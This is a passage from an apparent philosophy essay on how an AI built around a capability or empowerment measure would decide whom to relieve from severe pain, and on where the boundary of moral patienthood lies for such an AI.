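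A third definition identifies people by need. The capability measure that Heitzig and Potham use can estimate how likely a person is to be free of severe pain soon if that is what she wants. The probability is close to one for a surgeon with a migraine and a packet of tablets, and for a paralysed woman whose nurses are attentive. It is low for the same woman on a badly run ward, and for the man with 32 channels and no call button. The AI would step in for anyone whose probability is below some level, say 90%. This picks out the right people more reliably than the other two definitions, but the designer has to name freedom from severe pain as something that matters, which is the kind of judgement that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

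The outer boundary of moral patienthood is no clearer. Birch counts human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, along with all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and insects. Most of these can act, but none can tell the people who treat or farm them what they want. An AI that protects only humans needs a reason to exclude other animals.

It may be better for the AI to apply the rule about severe pain to everyone in the building, whatever group they belong to, and to use competence only to decide who answers when it offers relief. If the AI misjudged competence, it would ask the wrong person, which is serious, but it would still offer the patient relief.
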